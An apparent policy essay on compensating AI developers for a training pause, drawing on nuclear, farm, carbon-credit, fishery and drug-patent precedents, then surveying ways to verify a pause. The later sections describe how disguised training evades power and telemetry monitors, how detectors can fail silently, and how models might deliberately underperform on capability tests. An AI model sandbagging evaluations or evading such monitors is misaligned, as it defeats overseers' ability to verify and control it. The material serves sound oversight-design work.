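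Congress receives reports on readiness, but no foreign inspector checks it. Outsiders instead look for explosions, and small ones are hard to detect. Tandon (2026) reports in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that the organisation monitoring the test ban says it can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. In September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives under the Nevada site to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment presumably also gave its crews practice at working underground.

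Nobody knows how long the United States would actually take to restart explosive nuclear testing, because it has not done so. President Trump said in October 2025 that it would. In May 2026 his energy secretary told the Senate that there was still no technical need for a test, though there might be political reasons for one, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*).

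### Paying for destruction

The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for dismantlement instead of a freeze. Congress created it in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes how it grew from an emergency response to that collapse into a wider effort to keep dangerous weapons away from hostile states and terrorists.

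The United States mostly supplied equipment and paid contractors, which left recipient governments with little cash to spend on something else. American officials could watch workers cut up bombers and blow up missile silos. By its own count, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles.

The Nunn-Lugar programme had its clearest success outside Russia. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, and all three had sent them to Russia by the end of 1996. None of them has tried to build a replacement. North Korea, which kept its reactor and spent fuel during its freeze, was producing plutonium again within a year of losing the oil shipments it received in return.

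Payment alone doesn't explain the difference. Ukraine never had full control over the weapons on its territory, and it also received reactor fuel and security assurances. A treaty already obliged Russia to destroy many of its missiles, so the money probably made this faster and safer rather than causing it. Russia accepted payment to destroy weapons that it no longer needed or couldn't afford to maintain, but it kept its weapons laboratories and its ability to make more weapons, and it built new missiles.

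Ukraine's later history would also worry anyone asked to dismantle, because a state that gives up its weapons can't take them back if the other side breaks its word. Russia was among the countries that promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and it invaded anyway.

### What carries over to AI

All the recipients, including North Korea, Iran and the American laboratories, would have kept their main assets without being paid. Payment made the most difference to staff, who would otherwise have found other work, and to specialised equipment that nobody used for anything else. AI companies would probably also keep their chips and weights through a pause without payment, so the payer's terms would mainly affect the training team.

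Keeping such a team together would probably cost more than the Soviet grants suggest. Soros's $500 had an effect because scientists had few other ways to earn a living in research, and AI researchers would be in that position only if the whole industry had paused.

The nuclear cases also give some support to freezes that leave a programme intact. Although North Korea could have restarted in under three months, the freeze held back its plutonium production for eight years. But the Yongbyon reactor was no more powerful in 2003 than in 1994. Iran's advanced centrifuges are a closer match for AI, where momentum and overhang would make the delay much shorter than the pause.

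An AI pause would also be harder to inspect. Under the nuclear freezes, inspectors could count fuel rods and weigh uranium, and making more of either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Bomb-grade material also has few civilian uses, so a large stock of it is suspicious by itself. Inspectors could count chips too, and a government could lock some of them in a monitored hall, as Iran did with its centrifuges, but inspectors could not use seals to track copied model weights.

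Locking up chips would also cost far more than locking up centrifuges, which would have earned little in use. If a company could rent out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each (an invented price), storing them for a year would cost it about $1.75 billion in revenue. Companies will therefore press to keep their chips running for customers. An inspector would then have to establish what thousands of working chips are being used for, whereas the IAEA could simply check that a seal was unbroken.

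Old nuclear technology, however, holds its value better than old AI models do. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, so stored fuel rods are as dangerous after a decade as on the first day. Stored model weights lose much of their value if rivals keep working.

Both freezes collapsed once the recipient stopped receiving its benefits. North Korea had already cheated by then, while Iran was still within its limits when the United States withdrew. A recipient that expects the payer to back out has good reason to keep the ability to restart, whatever the contract pays for. An American AI company could sue its government for a missed payment, but China would have no court to turn to if the United States cut off its chips again. It would probably insist on keeping its training programme intact, as Iran did with its centrifuges.

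## What happened when firms and farmers were paid not to produce

Each nuclear freeze happened only once, so nobody can compare North Korea with an otherwise identical country that received no oil. Governments and companies have paid many farmers and firms to hold back production, and economists can sometimes compare the recipients with similar farmers and firms that were not paid. The contracts contain many of the terms that a payer might write into an AI pause, although fields and fishing boats have little in common with AI models.

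### Retiring one field and planting another

Since the mid-1980s, the U.S. Conservation Reserve Program has paid farmers a yearly rent to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land for 10 to 15 years. Resources for the Future's *Conservation and Community* reports that the program recently covered 24.6 million acres and cost about $2.2 billion a year, or roughly $89 an acre.

A farmer who retires one field may plough up another, a response economists call slippage. With less land in crops, the next-best field becomes more worthwhile to plant, and the tractors and workers from the retired field are available to farm it. In 2000 the economist JunJie Wu estimated that for every 100 acres retired in the central United States, farmers brought 20 acres of other land into crops.

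Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation*, reproduced Wu's result but doubted that the programme had caused the new cropland. Farmers choose whether to enrol land at about the same time as they choose what else to plant, so a region with many barely profitable fields could have both high enrolment and a lot of new cropland without one causing the other. After correcting for this and other problems, they found no convincing evidence of slippage. Wu (2005), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, replied that their objection didn't fit the programme's rules or the data.

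Later work with better data suggests that slippage exists but is smaller than Wu thought. Fleming (2010), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, used satellite images of 1,053 counties to identify land that became cropland between 1992 and 2001. He compared this with enrolment in 1990 and found slippage of about 4 acres per 100, which fell to 3 after he allowed for similarities between neighbouring counties. Most of the slippage was on grassland, the cheapest land to convert.

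Uchida (2014), in *Indirect Land Use Effects of Conservation*, followed individual farms through the agricultural censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992. After enrolling, the average participant converted 14% of its uncropped land to crops, and farms with more uncropped land converted more. The 14% is a share of uncropped land, so it can't be compared directly with the other estimates. At that rate, a farm that retired 200 acres and had 100 uncropped acres would convert 14 acres, or 7 for every 100 retired.

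Slippage within a farm is possible because the contract covers only a field, not the whole farm. Uchida suggests restricting what participants do with their other land. An AI contract would have the same weakness if it banned training only in a named data centre. The company could serve its customers from that data centre and train somewhere else. It could switch chips between these uses far more easily than a farmer can turn pasture into a wheat field, so slippage could approach 100% unless the contract covered all the company's computing, including any it rents.

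Spare equipment can also raise production elsewhere. Fleming points out that a farmer with spare tractor time can hire it out to a nearby farm, which can then plant more. A paused AI company might similarly rent its chips to a competitor that hasn't paused.

### Paying for land that farmers would not have planted

Slippage may be a smaller problem than paying people for what they would have done anyway. *Land use impacts of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Rosenberg and Pratt, 2024) measured this using the 2016 enrolment round, in which the government scored every field farmers offered and accepted those above a cutoff. Fields just above and below the cutoff were nearly alike, so any difference in their later use was probably due to the programme.

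Each extra acre enrolled took only 0.30 acres out of crops. Without the contract, 0.32 acres would have been grassland, 0.25 would have been in a mixture of forage uses, and nearly all of the rest would have been idle. By this estimate, the government got no reduction in cropland from 70 of every 100 acres it paid for, a far larger loss than even Wu's figure for slippage.

The result applies to fields near the cutoff in an unusually selective year, when the government rejected about 82% of the land offered. Many of the fields were also returning for another contract, and Rosenberg and Pratt found that new fields displaced more cropland than returning ones. Hellerstein's *USDA Land Retirement Programs* reports an older estimate that only about 8% of the enrolled land would have left production without the programme.

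A government renewing an AI pause would face this problem too. After several years, the company's training team might have broken up and its managers might have lost interest in frontier models, in which case the government would be paying to prevent training that nobody planned. The first payment could also be wasted if the company would have paused anyway. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run by six weeks in 2026 without compensation, so a government that had paid for that postponement would have bought no extra delay.

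### When the contracts ended

*The Fate of Land in Expiring Conservation Reserve Program Contracts, 2013-16* (Bigelow, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) tracked 7.6 million acres whose contracts ran out in those four years. Farmers re-enrolled 36% of the land, put 51% into crops, and left most of the remaining 13% under grass or trees. So about four-fifths of the land that stopped earning rent was back in crops within a few years.

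Other periods look very different. A study cited by Bigelow and colleagues found that about 84% of the land in contracts that expired between 1998 and 2007 did not go back to crops, including land that farmers enrolled again. Corn prices probably explain part of the difference. In 2018 dollars, corn averaged $2.96 a bushel in 1998–2007 and $3.83 in 2014–17. Farmers also had fewer chances to renew in the later period, because the government held only two general enrolment rounds, one of them small.

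The contracts also required farmers to plant something in place of crops, and what they planted affected how much land went back to crops afterwards. Of the land that left the programme in 2013–16, farmers put 65% of the former wetland into annual crops but only 13% of the land that had been under trees. In Georgia, 92% of the land that left was still under trees. A farmer can plough up grass in a season, but clearing a plantation is expensive and means giving up timber.

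A payer could apply this to AI by choosing a form of inactivity that is expensive to reverse. Leaving a cluster switched off would be easy to reverse, like planting grass. Requiring the company to convert a data centre to hardware that runs models well but trains them poorly would be more like planting trees, because the company would earn money from the new use and lose that income by switching back. However, the comparison with 1998–2007 would hold only if demand for AI were weak when the pause ended, and demand has been growing quickly.

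### Land that came back more productive

Jacobson (2013) concludes in *Temporal Spillovers in Land Conservation* that some retired land became more likely to grow crops than if it had never entered the programme. Farmers mostly retire their worse fields, so comparing that land with farmland in general makes the programme look as if it keeps land out of crops. Jacobson instead compared land that had left the programme by 1997 with land that farmers had left uncultivated for a time without being paid to. Both groups had been growing crops in 1982.

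Jacobson estimates that land that had been in the programme was 22–27 percentage points more likely to be growing crops in 1997 than otherwise similar unpaid land. If 30% of the unpaid land had returned to crops, for example, 52–57% of the programme land would have.

Ten years of rest improves soil, and the government paid up to half the cost of planting cover that improved it further. Jacobson compares this to a subsidised fallow period. Former programme land had the further advantage that farmers could immediately count it towards certain other farm subsidies, which was often impossible for land they had idled on their own.

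The estimate covers only land whose owners chose to leave the program, and some of them may have left because they wanted to farm the land. The unpaid fields could also have been worse in ways the data didn't record, although they were slightly better on the recorded measures.

A compute-for-pause scheme is similar to paying a farmer to leave a field fallow, because soil recovers while it is unused and a developer may restart with better methods. AI capability could improve much more than soil does, since there is a limit to how much a field can recover.

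### Making more waste in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce the greenhouse gas HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories could earn carbon credits to sell by destroying this gas. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit for each tonne peaked above €24 in 2008. A factory could therefore profit by making extra HFC-23 just to destroy it.

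*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined three Russian projects that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, both strong greenhouse gases. At first, safeguards in the project documents prevented the plants from earning more by producing more waste gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the projects removed those safeguards in 2011. All three then produced more waste gas than ever before.

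Higher demand for the plants' ordinary products doesn't seem to explain the increase. In at least two plants, output of the main product didn't rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud (The Daily Star, *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*), but the timing is hard to attribute to chance. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an earlier study of projects in developing countries, also found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it.

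The damage to the scheme as a whole is less certain. Carbon Pulse describes a later study by Resources for the Future of the 19 HFC-23 projects in developing countries. Some factories received too many credits because they had increased production in 2001–2004, the years that would determine how many they could earn. Others received too few, and the errors may have cancelled out overall. Even so, this is evidence that factories can inflate a payment based on past output if they expect it.

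Paying firms to destroy waste sometimes works better. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions*, judged that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably didn't represent real extra cuts in emissions. But one of the six largest project types they studied closely, destroying nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, did well.

In an AI pause, it would be risky to base compensation on how much training a company had recently done. Suppose a government offers $2 for every chip-hour of training forgone in a one-year pause, and estimates those hours from the company's average training use in the previous quarter. The company moves 20,000 chips from serving customers to training for that quarter. If customers had been paying $2 per chip-hour, the company loses about $88 million in sales but raises its compensation by about $350 million.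 The extra training may also give it a stronger model at the start of the pause.

Fixing the amount in advance, as suggested earlier, would prevent this only if the government used figures from before anyone had proposed the pause and didn't update them at each renewal.

US farm policy has a milder version of the same flaw. In the conservation programme's early years, land qualified only if it had grown crops in two of the five most recent years, which gave farmers a reason to keep planting poor fields or start planting new ones. If only companies that had recently trained a frontier model qualified for pause payments, a company slightly behind the frontier would have a similar reason to start a training run.

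### Buying back fishing boats

When a fishery has too many boats, a government may buy some of them, or their permits, and retire them permanently, which is close to paying for dismantlement.

In 2003 a buyback removed 91 vessels and 239 permits from the trawl fishery for groundfish off the US Pacific coast and from related crab and shrimp fisheries. According to *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017), the government contributed $10 million and lent $36 million, which the remaining boats were to repay over 30 years through a fee on their catch. The total was about $505,000 per vessel, including permits. The study compared the extra profit from the removed boats' share of the catch with the cost of the loan. It concluded that a buyback can pay for itself if each remaining boat also has a fixed share of the permitted catch.

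Without limits like these, capacity tends to come back. If anyone can enter the fishery, new boats can replace the old ones, and owners who sold their boats can use the money to return. Even if entry is closed, the remaining owners can install bigger engines or better gear, which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls "capital stuffing".

*Having it all*, a review of fishery buybacks in Australia, the United States, British Columbia and Norway, found that they can reduce fishing capacity and raise profits, at least in the short term. None of the four was a resounding success. Capacity is also hard to measure, because a new engine can change how much a boat catches without changing the number of boats.

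A buyback that owners expect can also increase capacity before it happens. Buying a boat is normally risky because the fishery might collapse and leave the boat nearly worthless. If the government often buys out owners in trouble, the possible loss is smaller and more people invest. This argument comes from economic theory and is hard to test, because nobody records which boats people bought only because they expected a buyback.

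The prospect of compensation may strongly encourage investment in AI, where companies are still deciding how much to build. Suppose a $10 billion data centre has an expected profit of $1.5 billion if nobody orders a halt, and there is a 20% chance of a halt that would make it worthless. The expected loss from a halt is $2 billion, so the company would not build it. If the company expects the government to cover three-quarters of any such loss, the expected loss falls to $500 million and the data centre is worth building. Promising compensation years before a pause could therefore leave more chips in place when the pause begins. A government could reduce this effect by announcing early that it won't compensate for anything built after a certain date.

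Buying out a single AI developer would resemble a buyback in an open fishery, because the developer's customers would move to competitors, which could spend their higher profits on more training. Limiting the industry's total number of chips would help, but newer chips are faster, so the limit would have to apply to computing power instead. Better algorithms would weaken even that limit, much as better gear lets a boat catch more fish.

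### Paying a competitor to wait

Drug companies have sometimes paid competitors to delay selling cheaper copies of their medicines, usually as part of settling a patent lawsuit. Lawyers call these reverse payments because the company accused of infringing a patent would normally pay the patent's owner.

A brand-name drug maker and a generic maker might both agree to a deal that keeps the generic off the market, because both can earn more that way. Suppose a brand-name drug earns its maker $500 million a year without competition. Once a generic copy arrives, the brand-name maker earns $200 million a year and the generic maker earns $100 million. The brand-name maker would pay up to $300 million a year to keep the copy off the market, and the generic maker would accept anything above $100 million. Patients lose because they keep paying the higher price.

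In *FTC v. Actavis*, the Federal Trade Commission challenged agreements over AndroGel, a testosterone drug. Its maker, Solvay, obtained a patent in 2003, and several companies prepared generic versions. Greenberg Traurig's *US Supreme Court Rules That Reverse Payments in Hatch-Waxman Litigation* explains that Solvay settled with Actavis, Paddock and Par. The three companies received millions of dollars, dropped their patent challenges, and agreed to provide promotional services and not to launch their versions until about five years before the patent expired.

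The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 in June 2013 that a patent holder can break antitrust law by paying a rival to stay out of the market. It told lower courts to apply the "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition case by case. According to UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020), the Court rejected both the view that a deal is safe if it stays within the patent's scope and the view that courts should presume every such deal illegal. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Actavis Inc* (2013) notes that a deal can be unlawful even if the promise to stay out ends before the patent does.

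It is unclear how much delay Solvay bought. If its patent would have survived in court, the settlement let the generics in about five years early; if not, the settlement kept them out for years. The Commission's case was about competition and did not measure how ready the generic companies remained.

The terms do suggest that the companies had good reason to stay ready. The contracts set a date when they could begin selling, and none of the reported conditions required them to abandon their products. A company that wasn't ready on that date would lose sales to the other two. But because the date was known, as in the earlier mothballing model, a company only had to be ready by then.

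An AI contract with a fixed restart date would work much the same way, and the payer should expect a launch soon after that date. The AndroGel settlements also show how the cost can multiply, since paying off one competitor would have helped Solvay little while two others were preparing copies. A leading AI developer that paid one rival to pause might have to pay several, and would run into the antitrust law that AI companies already face over their alleged unpaid slowdown.

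### When payment reduced capacity

Payments reduced capacity most reliably when they permanently removed an asset and other rules stopped anyone from replacing it, as in the Pacific groundfish fishery. Temporary contracts also had lasting effects when the changes they brought were expensive to reverse, as with trees, or when production had become less profitable by the time the contracts ended. From 1998 to 2007, most farmland under contract stayed out of crops even though farmers were free to plant it once their contracts expired.

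Capacity survived when the contract set a date for returning to production, or paid for inactivity without making the asset harder to use again. Capacity grew when owners could earn more by producing more beforehand, as the owners of the chemical plants did, or when the payment improved the asset, as it did for some farmland. Owners who expected a rescue could also expand capacity, though the evidence for this is mostly theoretical.

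A simple AI pause would meet few of the conditions for a lasting reduction. A developer can restart quickly, and it will probably find frontier models at least as profitable when the pause ends. The groundfish buyback suggests a stricter contract, in which a government buys and destroys computing hardware and caps the combined computing power that developers may own. Like the ban on rebuilding discussed earlier, the cap would have to outlast the payments.

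## How retained capability could be detected

A government that caps a developer's computing power needs some way to count it. If the government is paying for a pause, it also needs to know whether the developer is doing anything the contract prohibits, what the developer still holds, and how quickly it could restart.

Suppose a company trains nothing for a year but keeps its model weights, its 100,000 chips and its whole team. An inspector looking for training runs would correctly report every month that there were none, yet the company could restart within weeks.

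Most proposals for verifying AI agreements deal mainly with prohibited work, because they are meant to catch cheating. The table shows how much each method could reveal about all three questions.

| Method | Is prohibited work running? | What does the developer hold? | How fast could it restart? | State of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and inspections | Indirectly, by finding undeclared chips | Chips only | A little | Mostly designs |
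| Network limits and records | Yes | No | No | Designs |
| Power measurements and chip readings | Yes | No | No | Tests on small numbers of chips and in simulations |
| Auditors with employee-level access | Yes | Most of the pipeline | Roughly | One long visit to a company that wasn't paused |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Sometimes | Skills and plans | Roughly | No test on a paid pause |
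| Tests of unreleased models | Only after a model exists | Finished models | A little | In use, but not to enforce a pause |
| Budgets, hiring and supplier contracts | Weakly | Staff, and chips on order | Roughly | No test on a paid pause |

### Finding and counting the chips

Chips are the easiest part of the pipeline to count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use this to propose a halt led by the United States and China, with three numerical limits:

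- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and "equivalents" converts other chips into H100s by computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- A training run of more than 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations.

The last limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

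The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take years to break the ban.

Better algorithms would gradually undo this. Epoch AI estimated gains of roughly threefold a year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in about ten weeks what would originally have taken them five years. This is one reason the proposal restricts research as well as training.

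To enforce a limit on chips, authorities have to know where the chips are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining a global registry with checks on buyers. The manufacturer would record each chip when it left the factory, and every later seller would identify the buyer and record the transfer. Owners would report where they kept their chips, and inspectors could visit to check the chips against the records. According to the paper, some of its mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, are not ready to use.

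A new registry would miss the chips that manufacturers had already sold. Scher and colleagues propose looking for these using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence agencies, electricity consumption and short-notice inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply data centres, which need much specialised equipment besides chips. It also suggests checking the design of facilities for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

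A complete chip registry would show part of what a developer holds. It would show, for example, whether China was adding chips during the kind of deal that LawAI proposes. But it would not cover weights, code or skills, and it could not show whether a company had kept its training team together.

### Telling training from customer service

If a pause allows a company to keep serving customers, inspectors have to find out what its chips are doing. This is harder than inspecting a nuclear plant, where the uranium's enrichment reveals how the operator has been using the plant. Computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, so an inspector who arrives after a training run has finished may find nothing unusual about the chips.

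Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can answer a customer's question by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this approach promising because it would probably work with existing technology and would be harder to fake than many other measures. However, it finds many drawbacks, and the limit would have to change if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

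Inspectors could also keep a record of all data that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that timestamps all the traffic and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes. The inspectors can later ask the company to show that the work it declared would have produced the same traffic. If it can't, the company may have used the data centre for something else.

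This design checks whether a declaration is complete and leaves others to decide whether the declared work is allowed. That would be a serious gap in a compute-for-pause scheme, because a company might truthfully declare a safety experiment that also makes its models more capable.

### Measuring electricity

Training also uses electricity in a recognisable way. The chips repeatedly process some data, work out how to adjust the model's weights, and update them. In a large run they all do this at the same time, so the data centre's power consumption rises and falls about once a second. A model that is only answering questions never updates its weights, and its power consumption is usually less regular.

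Researchers have tried to identify what AI chips are being used for with measurements from the chip itself, its power cables and the whole data centre. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, and tested 162 kinds of work on nine chip models. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, which lets an inspector take measurements without trusting the company's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but first recorded the permitted work, then looked for anything that didn't match. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter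 for an entire data centre.

| Test | Ordinary conditions | When the operator disguises training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: readings from the chip | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% for the hardest cases | Someone must protect the readings from tampering |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on the power cables | 97% classified correctly | At least 98% with an extra rule for the hardest disguise, 48–88% without it | One chip |
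| Kimpson: probe and recordings of permitted work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected | One chip, and the recordings must be complete and honest |
| Kimpson and colleagues: meter for the whole data centre | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day | Simulated data |

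Nobody has published a test like these on a working frontier data centre. Still, the results suggest that secret training would be inefficient even where the detectors sometimes fail. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28–69%. In the simulated data centre, only one type of disguise regularly evaded the best detector, and small training experiments suggest that a company using it would need 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

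The classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Even with these error rates, most of its alarms could be false, because real violations should be rare. If an inspector used it to check 1,000 jobs, of which 10 were secret training runs, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 30 legitimate jobs, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

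A meter that raises false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods would raise about three a day at a compliant data centre. Kimpson and colleagues cut this to roughly one per thousand days by combining evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. Large batches of customer requests could still cause false alarms, because they can produce a regular cycle that looks like training.

Kimpson also shows how such a system can fail, sometimes without anyone noticing. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so an inspector would have known something was wrong. Corrupted recordings were more dangerous because the monitor could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can catch some, but not all, of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off.

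Even a perfect power meter would provide incomplete information about a paused company. If the contract permits safety research, some training is legitimate, and electricity use doesn't reveal what the training is for. It also doesn't show whether the company's training team has left or is waiting to resume work when the pause ends.

Hardware could prevent prohibited training as well as detect it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that would monitor the instructions sent to an AI chip, block prohibited ones, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The parties to an agreement could jointly update the rules on what it blocks. The processor was still a proposal in 2025, but it would directly affect how soon a company could restart, because the company couldn't use those chips for a prohibited run until the other parties agreed.

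### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who works inside the company can investigate all three questions. AI Futures Project distinguishes several levels of access. Auditors might see only what the company publishes, or they might also question it and test its models. With employee-level access, they could use the company's internal systems. At the fullest level, they would be stationed inside the company permanently, perhaps with equipment to measure computing use directly.

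An auditor could check for prohibited work by comparing the company's own record of jobs with the computing time each team used, then asking about any discrepancies. She could also list the models, datasets and working training code the company holds, and estimate the restart time from whichever asset would take longest to restore.

That last step would involve a lot of guesswork. As with the American estimates for resuming nuclear tests, the answer would depend on the goal, because repeating an old training run should take less time than building a much better model. A rehearsal could give the auditor a more reliable figure, but it would also give the team the practice it needed to stay ready.

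METR's stay at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a trial of on-site auditing. It gave METR information that no meter outside the building could have provided, though Anthropic's redactions kept much of it from the public. A government paying for a pause could require full access for its own auditors, but the public might still see very little of what they found.

A rule against using AI for AI research would also require auditors to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error, and suggests that AI systems could do part of the auditing. A company could wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards, which it can't do with a human who has seen its secrets.

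The group recommends choosing auditors and negotiating their access before any pause begins. It expects agreement to be harder between countries, partly because the United States and China would have to accept the same auditors. An audit of readiness is also particularly sensitive because a foreign auditor who knows where the weights are and which engineers matter most could help her government steal the model or disrupt a restart.

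### What the staff know

Employees know things that don't appear in any log, such as whether their managers expect the pause to end soon. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers to enforce a ban on certain research. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to do this research.

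Inspectors could check medium-sized training runs against a list of approved methods. If a company used an unfamiliar method that worked unusually well, that would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. This is one of the few checks that could reveal better algorithms before a company used them in a frontier model.

Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 18% if ten people know and 87% if a hundred do. These figures are only illustrative, because employees influence one another and those who own shares may have reason to keep quiet. Strong legal protection and rewards could make each person more likely to report.

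A whistleblower needs some wrongdoing to report, and a company that keeps its training team together is not breaking a contract that permits it to do so. An employee who told a journalist about the team might be breaching confidentiality for no public benefit. To learn from staff how ready the company is to resume training, the payer would have to write regular interviews into the contract. Useful questions would include who had left the training team, what the rest were working on, and when they last ran the full training code.

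Interviews would give only a partial view. An engineer may know her own system well but not whether the company has kept its chip orders, and managers may honestly overestimate how quickly their old teams could work together again.

### Tests of unreleased models

An evaluator can regularly test a company's unreleased models to see whether they are improving. The AI Futures Project suggests using a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and adding some private tests so that companies can't prepare for all of them. If scores rose during a pause, the company would have either broken the contract or made progress that the contract failed to prohibit.

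A company might want a model to do badly on these tests. The group thinks evaluators could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested skills and seeing whether its performance jumped, and by having AI auditors review the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

These tests directly measure what the company could release tomorrow, but are a much weaker guide to what it could build next year. A new data centre won't affect any model's score, and neither will a better algorithm that nobody has yet used in a large training run. The scores could therefore stay flat throughout the pause while the company accumulated a large overhang of unused capability.

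### Budgets, hiring and supplier contracts

Financial records can reveal preparations that don't yet involve computation. A payer could ask for the company's research budget, its payroll by team, and its contracts for chips, electricity and construction. A sudden order for networking equipment suited to large training runs would suggest that the company was preparing for one. Auditors could compare the company's records with those of its suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using suppliers' records mainly to find hidden data centres.

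Public documents already contain some of this information. For example, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed very large computing commitments, although the company signed contracts of that size in the ordinary course of business. A contract for chips to be delivered next year is good evidence that the company will have more chips then, but it doesn't help much in predicting how the company will use them.

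Hiring data from outside a company can be very unreliable, as the conflicting estimates for Anthropic showed, so a contract should give the payer access to payroll records. Those records would show who was employed, but not how well they could still work together on a large training run.

### Breakout time

Restart time measures how soon a developer could return to its old work. A government worried about a catastrophe would also want to know how soon that work could produce something dangerous. The September 2026 proposal to delete the weights of some frontier models offers a way to define that second period. It is modeled on the nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb.

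Breakout time for AI would be the time a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from the most capable permitted AI to a specified dangerous capability. The proposal specifies AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help someone carry out a biological attack. For a paused company, the rough calculation is:

breakout time = restart time + time from the permitted model to the dangerous capability

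Breakout time has to be longer than the time needed to detect a violation, decide what to do and act. If inspectors take four months to notice and governments take another six to respond, a breakout time of eight months is too short.

The proposed breakout time is two to three years. One year would be acceptable under the proposal, since it should give slow institutions time to react, but the target includes a large margin because the estimate could be badly wrong. If an intended three years turned out to be one, that would still be tolerable, while an intended one year that turned out to be four months might not be.

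Nuclear inspectors calculate breakout time from a country's centrifuges and uranium stock, then use it to decide how often to visit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI has no equivalent calculation because the science of predicting how quickly it will improve is not mature. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and it's hard to predict what a model will be able to do from the amount of computing power used.

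AI also helps to build its own successor, so a developer halfway to a dangerous AI may cover the second half much faster, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the rest any faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at research takes 18 months at full speed, with about 15 months for the first half of the distance and about 3 for the second. A pause halfway would therefore leave a breakout time of only about 3 months, compared with 18 for a pause at the starting point.

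Those figures come from an illustrative model, but real measurements are similarly uncertain. Suppose developers would need 24 months to reach the dangerous capability at the pace of 2024 and 2025. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast, which would cut the time to 12 months. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, which would mean between about 18 and 8 months. An inspector can't tell from this whether the breakout time is above or below one year, and the breakout time would be shorter if progress kept accelerating.

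Breakout time can also shrink during a pause that everyone obeys. In the same model, the weaker of two countries would need 12 months to secretly catch up with its paused rival if it started when the pause began, but only 8.61 months if it started a year later, because both countries would have more chips by then. Tests of their AI systems would not detect this change, because the gap between those systems would be the same. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

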